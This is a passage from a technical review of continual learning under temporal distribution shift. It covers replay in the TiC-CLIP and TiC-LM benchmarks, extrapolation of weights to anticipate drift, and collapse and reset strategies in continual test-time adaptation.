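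The ratio can make a method that learns every year poorly look well adapted, because it compares each method's score with that of the same method trained on the test year. On satellite images, Synaptic Intelligence, a method similar to EWC, had a higher average ratio than fine-tuning (80.1% against 75.9%) but slightly lower accuracy on future years (26.8% against 27.1%).

The same experiment helps to explain ERM's large lead on satellite images in Wild-Time, where ERM trained on all the earlier years together. When Iovine and colleagues trained it on one year at a time, it reached 25.7% on future years, just behind fine-tuning. Its lead in Wild-Time probably came from pooling the data, as joint training does, rather than from its loss function.

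### Scoring the past, present and future together

Two larger benchmarks pair every training date with every test date, so they score each model on past, current and future periods.

Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023), in *TiC-CLIP*, added dates to 12.7 billion image-caption pairs from the web, covering 2014 to 2022. They trained CLIP models in seven yearly steps, combining the earliest years into the first. The main dated test was retrieval, in which a model matches images with their captions. They also tested each final model on ImageNet and six shifted versions of it.

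The table compares training on new data alone with replaying all the old data, in their largest experiment. Both methods continued from the previous year's model and used the same amount of compute.

| Training | Past years | Current year | Future years | ImageNet | Shifted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 63.1% | 68.9% | 56.8% | 66.5% | 54.2% |
| New data and all old data | 70.7% | 68.5% | 57.1% | 71.6% | 58.8% |

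Replay raised accuracy on past years by 7.6 points and changed scores on current and future years by less than half a point. Retention therefore involved almost no trade-off here, but it also did little for future performance. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on shifted ImageNet and 5.1 on ordinary ImageNet, so replay improved the model generally without making it especially robust to distribution shift.

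A limited replay buffer did almost as well as replaying all the old data. In the second-largest experiment, a buffer no bigger than one year's data, divided equally among the earlier years, gave 60.9% on past years, compared with 62.1% for full replay and 52.6% for no replay.

Garg and colleagues also found that robustness to altered images did not predict robustness to changes in data over time. OpenAI's original CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, were slightly more robust than newer public models on the ImageNet variants. But they were about 8% less accurate on retrieval tasks using data from 2021 and 2022, and the gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19.

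The corresponding benchmark for language models, *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), shows a clearer conflict. It uses 114 monthly snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. Li, Armandpour and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the first month and then updated it once for each later month, for a total of 440 billion tokens. They compared two kinds of replay. In "half replay", half of each month's training tokens are new and the rest come equally from all earlier months. In "equal replay", every month so far supplies the same share, so by the hundredth month only 1% of the training data is new.

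They compared the continual model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, with that of a model trained on all the months together. The table gives the difference in log-perplexity multiplied by 100, which is roughly the percentage by which the continual model's perplexity is higher. Negative numbers mean the continual model did better.

| Test text | Past: no replay | Past: half | Past: equal | Future: no replay | Future: half | Future: equal |
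|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 8.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.4 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 4.8 | 0.0 | −2.5 | 1.3 | −1.1 | −2.2 |
| NumPy documentation | 5.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 15.8 | 17.6 |
| PyTorch documentation | −2.0 | 2.0 | 10.6 | 17.5 | 18.9 | 23.8 |

On general web pages, replay removed nearly all forgetting but made predictions of future pages slightly worse. Equal replay also raised the current month's figure from −1.1 to 4.4, while half replay raised it only to 0.7. EWC reduced the figure for past pages from 8.2 to 5.5, and LwF left it unchanged.

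On the specialised tests, replay improved both past and future scores for mathematics and for NumPy, an older programming library that features most in the early snapshots. It lowered both scores for Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, and for PyTorch, a newer library. PyTorch came out in 2016 and the test covers documentation from 2021 onwards, so even the "past" versions are newer than most of the replayed pages. The drop in past scores was therefore not a loss of retention in the usual sense.

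Li and colleagues suggest that equal replay did worse on their benchmark than in TiC-CLIP because theirs has over ten times as many steps, which leaves much less room for new data. The theory of critical task duration likewise predicts that old data become a burden when they conflict with the current task for long enough, although neither benchmark tested it.

Models retained some knowledge without replay. On Wikipedia facts that had not changed between two dates, they sometimes did best years after the matching snapshot, probably because later web pages repeat the same facts and so have an effect similar to replay. Half replay still helped a little on past versions of these facts, lowering the figure from 2.6 to 1.7.

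The practical alternative to continual training is retraining from scratch. A continually trained model with half replay and a learning rate that declined over the whole sequence came close to or beat a series of models retrained about every two years, with 2.6 times less compute. On general web pages, its figures were −0.2 for the past and 15.4 for the future, against −0.3 and 16.3 for the retrained series. The retrained models did better on NumPy and on a set of standard benchmarks.

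### Learning the direction of drift

Another approach, temporal domain generalisation, aims to anticipate the next change. The training data come from an ordered series of periods and the test data from a later one. *FreKoo++* (2026) distinguishes between learning a model that works in the next period and learning a rule that produces suitable weights for any future date.

The simplest method extends the latest change in the weights:

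θ_future = θ_now + α(θ_now − θ_previous).

In the earlier single-weight model, the best value was 3 in the first period and 4 in the second, so the formula gives 5 with α = 1. If the best value then moves to 5, extrapolating from 4 to 5 reduces the squared error from 1 to 0. If it stays at 4, extrapolation raises the error from 0 to 1. If it returns to 3, the error rises from 1 to 4, and α = −1 would have been the right choice.

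In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested this formula on news text and Wild-Time data, without access to future data. They also tried averaging past models and shrinking the latest model's weights towards zero. None of these methods consistently beat the latest model unchanged. Shrinking the weights improved predictions of news text slightly but did less well on the Wild-Time tasks.

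They then used future data to choose the best α for news summarisation, which was frequently below 1 and sometimes negative. The weights had followed a smooth path, but the latest step predicted the next one poorly. Although extrapolation did not help, models that continued from the previous month's weights predicted future text better than models that started afresh from the same pretrained checkpoint each time.

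More complex methods learn a model of the drift itself. *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025) describes methods that do this with recurrent networks, differential equations for continuous change, or matrices that map each period's state to the next. Madaan and colleagues object that such methods had worked only on small models, since predicting millions of weights from about ten yearly checkpoints is hardly feasible.

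Two recent methods reduce the size of that problem. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) keeps a pretrained model fixed and predicts only how a small update to it will change. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) trains an expert for each period and combines the experts' weights. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) takes a more cautious approach. It sets how much each past period counts in a final round of fine-tuning, without predicting any weights. This improved most of the Wild-Time methods on yearbook portraits.

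All of these methods depend on an assumption about how the data will change. *Learning Robust Spectral Dynamics for Temporal Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that many of them expect small, steady changes, and so have trouble with seasonal patterns and short-lived noise. Madaan and colleagues argue that progress depends more on finding justified assumptions about the drift than on new algorithms. Their experiments cannot rule out that a learned model of drift would succeed where the drift is regular.

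### Adapting without labels

The methods described so far update a model on labelled data, but a vehicle's camera can record rain or fog before anyone can label the images. Continual test-time adaptation updates a trained model on the unlabelled test data as they arrive. According to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), its two main dangers are that the model forgets what it learned in training and that errors in its own predictions accumulate.

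Many of these methods minimise entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. With two classes, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 have an entropy of 0.61, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. Lowering entropy therefore makes the model more confident. The hope is that confident predictions are usually right, so that strengthening them also moves uncertain cases to the correct side.

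The formula contains nothing about the correct answer. With two classes and log-odds z in favour of the first, the slope of the entropy is

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p).

A training step therefore raises z when it is positive and lowers it when it is negative. If the model is wrong about an image, the step makes it more confident in the wrong answer. The changed weights then affect its predictions on the next images, and errors in those predictions feed further updates. A model that assigns every image to the same class with complete confidence is useless, but it minimises the loss because its predictions have zero entropy. Researchers use the term "collapse" for the drift towards this solution.

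Collapse can take a long time to appear. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million ImageNet images per run, ten times as many as the usual test. Each image has two corruptions, such as noise and blur, and one fades out as the other grows stronger. They set the mixture to keep an unadapted network's accuracy at about 34%, 17% or 2% throughout a run.

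The table gives average accuracy over these long runs. The last three methods use the same loss function, which minimises entropy but skips images with very uncertain or repetitive predictions.

| Method | Protection against collapse | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Not needed | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Updated feature statistics | Trains no weights | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
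| Tent | None | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | Skips some images | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | ETA with a penalty for leaving the original weights | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | ETA with a return to the original weights every 1,000 batches | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent, the basic entropy method, ended up performing far worse than the model it was meant to improve. ETA reached 43.8% and appeared stable on the shorter test, but it collapsed on the medium and hard levels of CCC. Anchoring and resetting both prevented this collapse. Anchoring limits how far errors can move the weights, much as EWC limits weight changes to protect an old task, while resetting erases the errors completely.

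Corruption does not change what an image shows, so the original model remains a sound starting point, and stability and robustness support each other in this setting. However, the benchmark does not measure retention directly, because it tests each model only on the current images and never again on clean ones.

### When resets discard too much

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, repeated the CCC tests with newer methods. Six of the ten published methods in their main comparison did worse than the unadapted model on the hard level. EATA was one of them, at 0.8%, although Press and colleagues had measured 8.7%. How well anchoring protects a model therefore seems to depend on the details of the setup. *CTTA-T* (2025) found a similar problem with text, where errors accumulated in all the earlier methods it tested on difficult sequences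 of tasks.

A fixed schedule resets some models too late and others when nothing is wrong. Lim and colleagues instead reset a model when its predictions concentrate on a few classes. They average the model's raw outputs over a batch, convert the average into probabilities, and measure how concentrated these are. When the concentration rises above its running average, they reset the layers nearest the output, and more layers if the rise is large. A penalty weighted by Fisher information then pulls important weights back towards values from earlier in the stream.

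They added this method and, separately, RDumb's fixed resets to ROID, which already mixes in the original weights as a safeguard. On the hard level, accuracy was 12.5% for ROID alone, 15.4% with fixed resets and 22.2% with adaptive ones. On the easy level, the three were within 2 points of each other. When the researchers made the length of each corruption unpredictable, fixed resets no longer helped on the hard level. In one set of runs they lowered accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while adaptive resets raised it to 21.6%.

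Full resets do the most harm when earlier conditions return. In another test, the same four corruptions returned 20 times. ROID's accuracy rose from 35.3% on the first visit to 38.0% on the last. With fixed resets it stayed almost level, at 35.6% and 35.8%, because the resets kept discarding what the model had learned. With adaptive, partial resets it rose from 35.7% to 43.0%. Forgetting recent conditions was the harmful kind of forgetting here, since retaining them improved later accuracy.

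### Gradual, sudden and reversible drift

The colour and shape example suggests why the kind of drift should matter. Shape gives the right answer 75% of the time in every period. Suppose an updated model always uses the rule that would have worked best in the previous period, even if that rule is to predict the opposite of what colour indicates.

If colour's agreement with the label falls from 90% to 10%, by 10 points a period, the updated model averages 76.9% over the eight periods after the first. That is slightly better than shape, because the previous period's rule is rarely far wrong. If the agreement jumps back and forth between 90% and 10%, the updated model always uses the wrong rule and scores 10%. If the agreement jumps to 10% and stays there, the model scores 10% in the first period after the jump and 90% in each later one, so its average is above 75% from the sixth period on.

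By this reasoning, updating should do better when changes are gradual or permanent, and invariant methods should do better when changes are sudden and likely to reverse. This is an inference, and the benchmarks support it only in part. Continual methods did best on paper titles, and training on new pages alone did best on Stack Overflow and PyTorch. In all three, usage appears to have changed permanently. Mathematics changes slowly, and old data improved performance there on both future and past data.

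Whether a model can safely be reset to its original weights also seems to depend on whether the drift is reversible. Resetting a vision model after fog is useful because the fog clears and the labels stay the same. Resetting a classifier of paper titles to its 2007 weights would restore outdated categories. None of the studies reviewed here compared resets on both kinds of drift.

There is even less evidence on sudden change. Yao and colleagues deliberately chose datasets that change gradually and left out one on drug binding that did not, so Wild-Time cannot show whether invariant methods do better after an abrupt shift. It also does not establish why they performed best at predicting hospital mortality. The relation between diagnoses and deaths may have been more stable than fine-tuning assumes, but the records cover only two training periods of three years each, too few to distinguish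 a trend from a temporary fluctuation.
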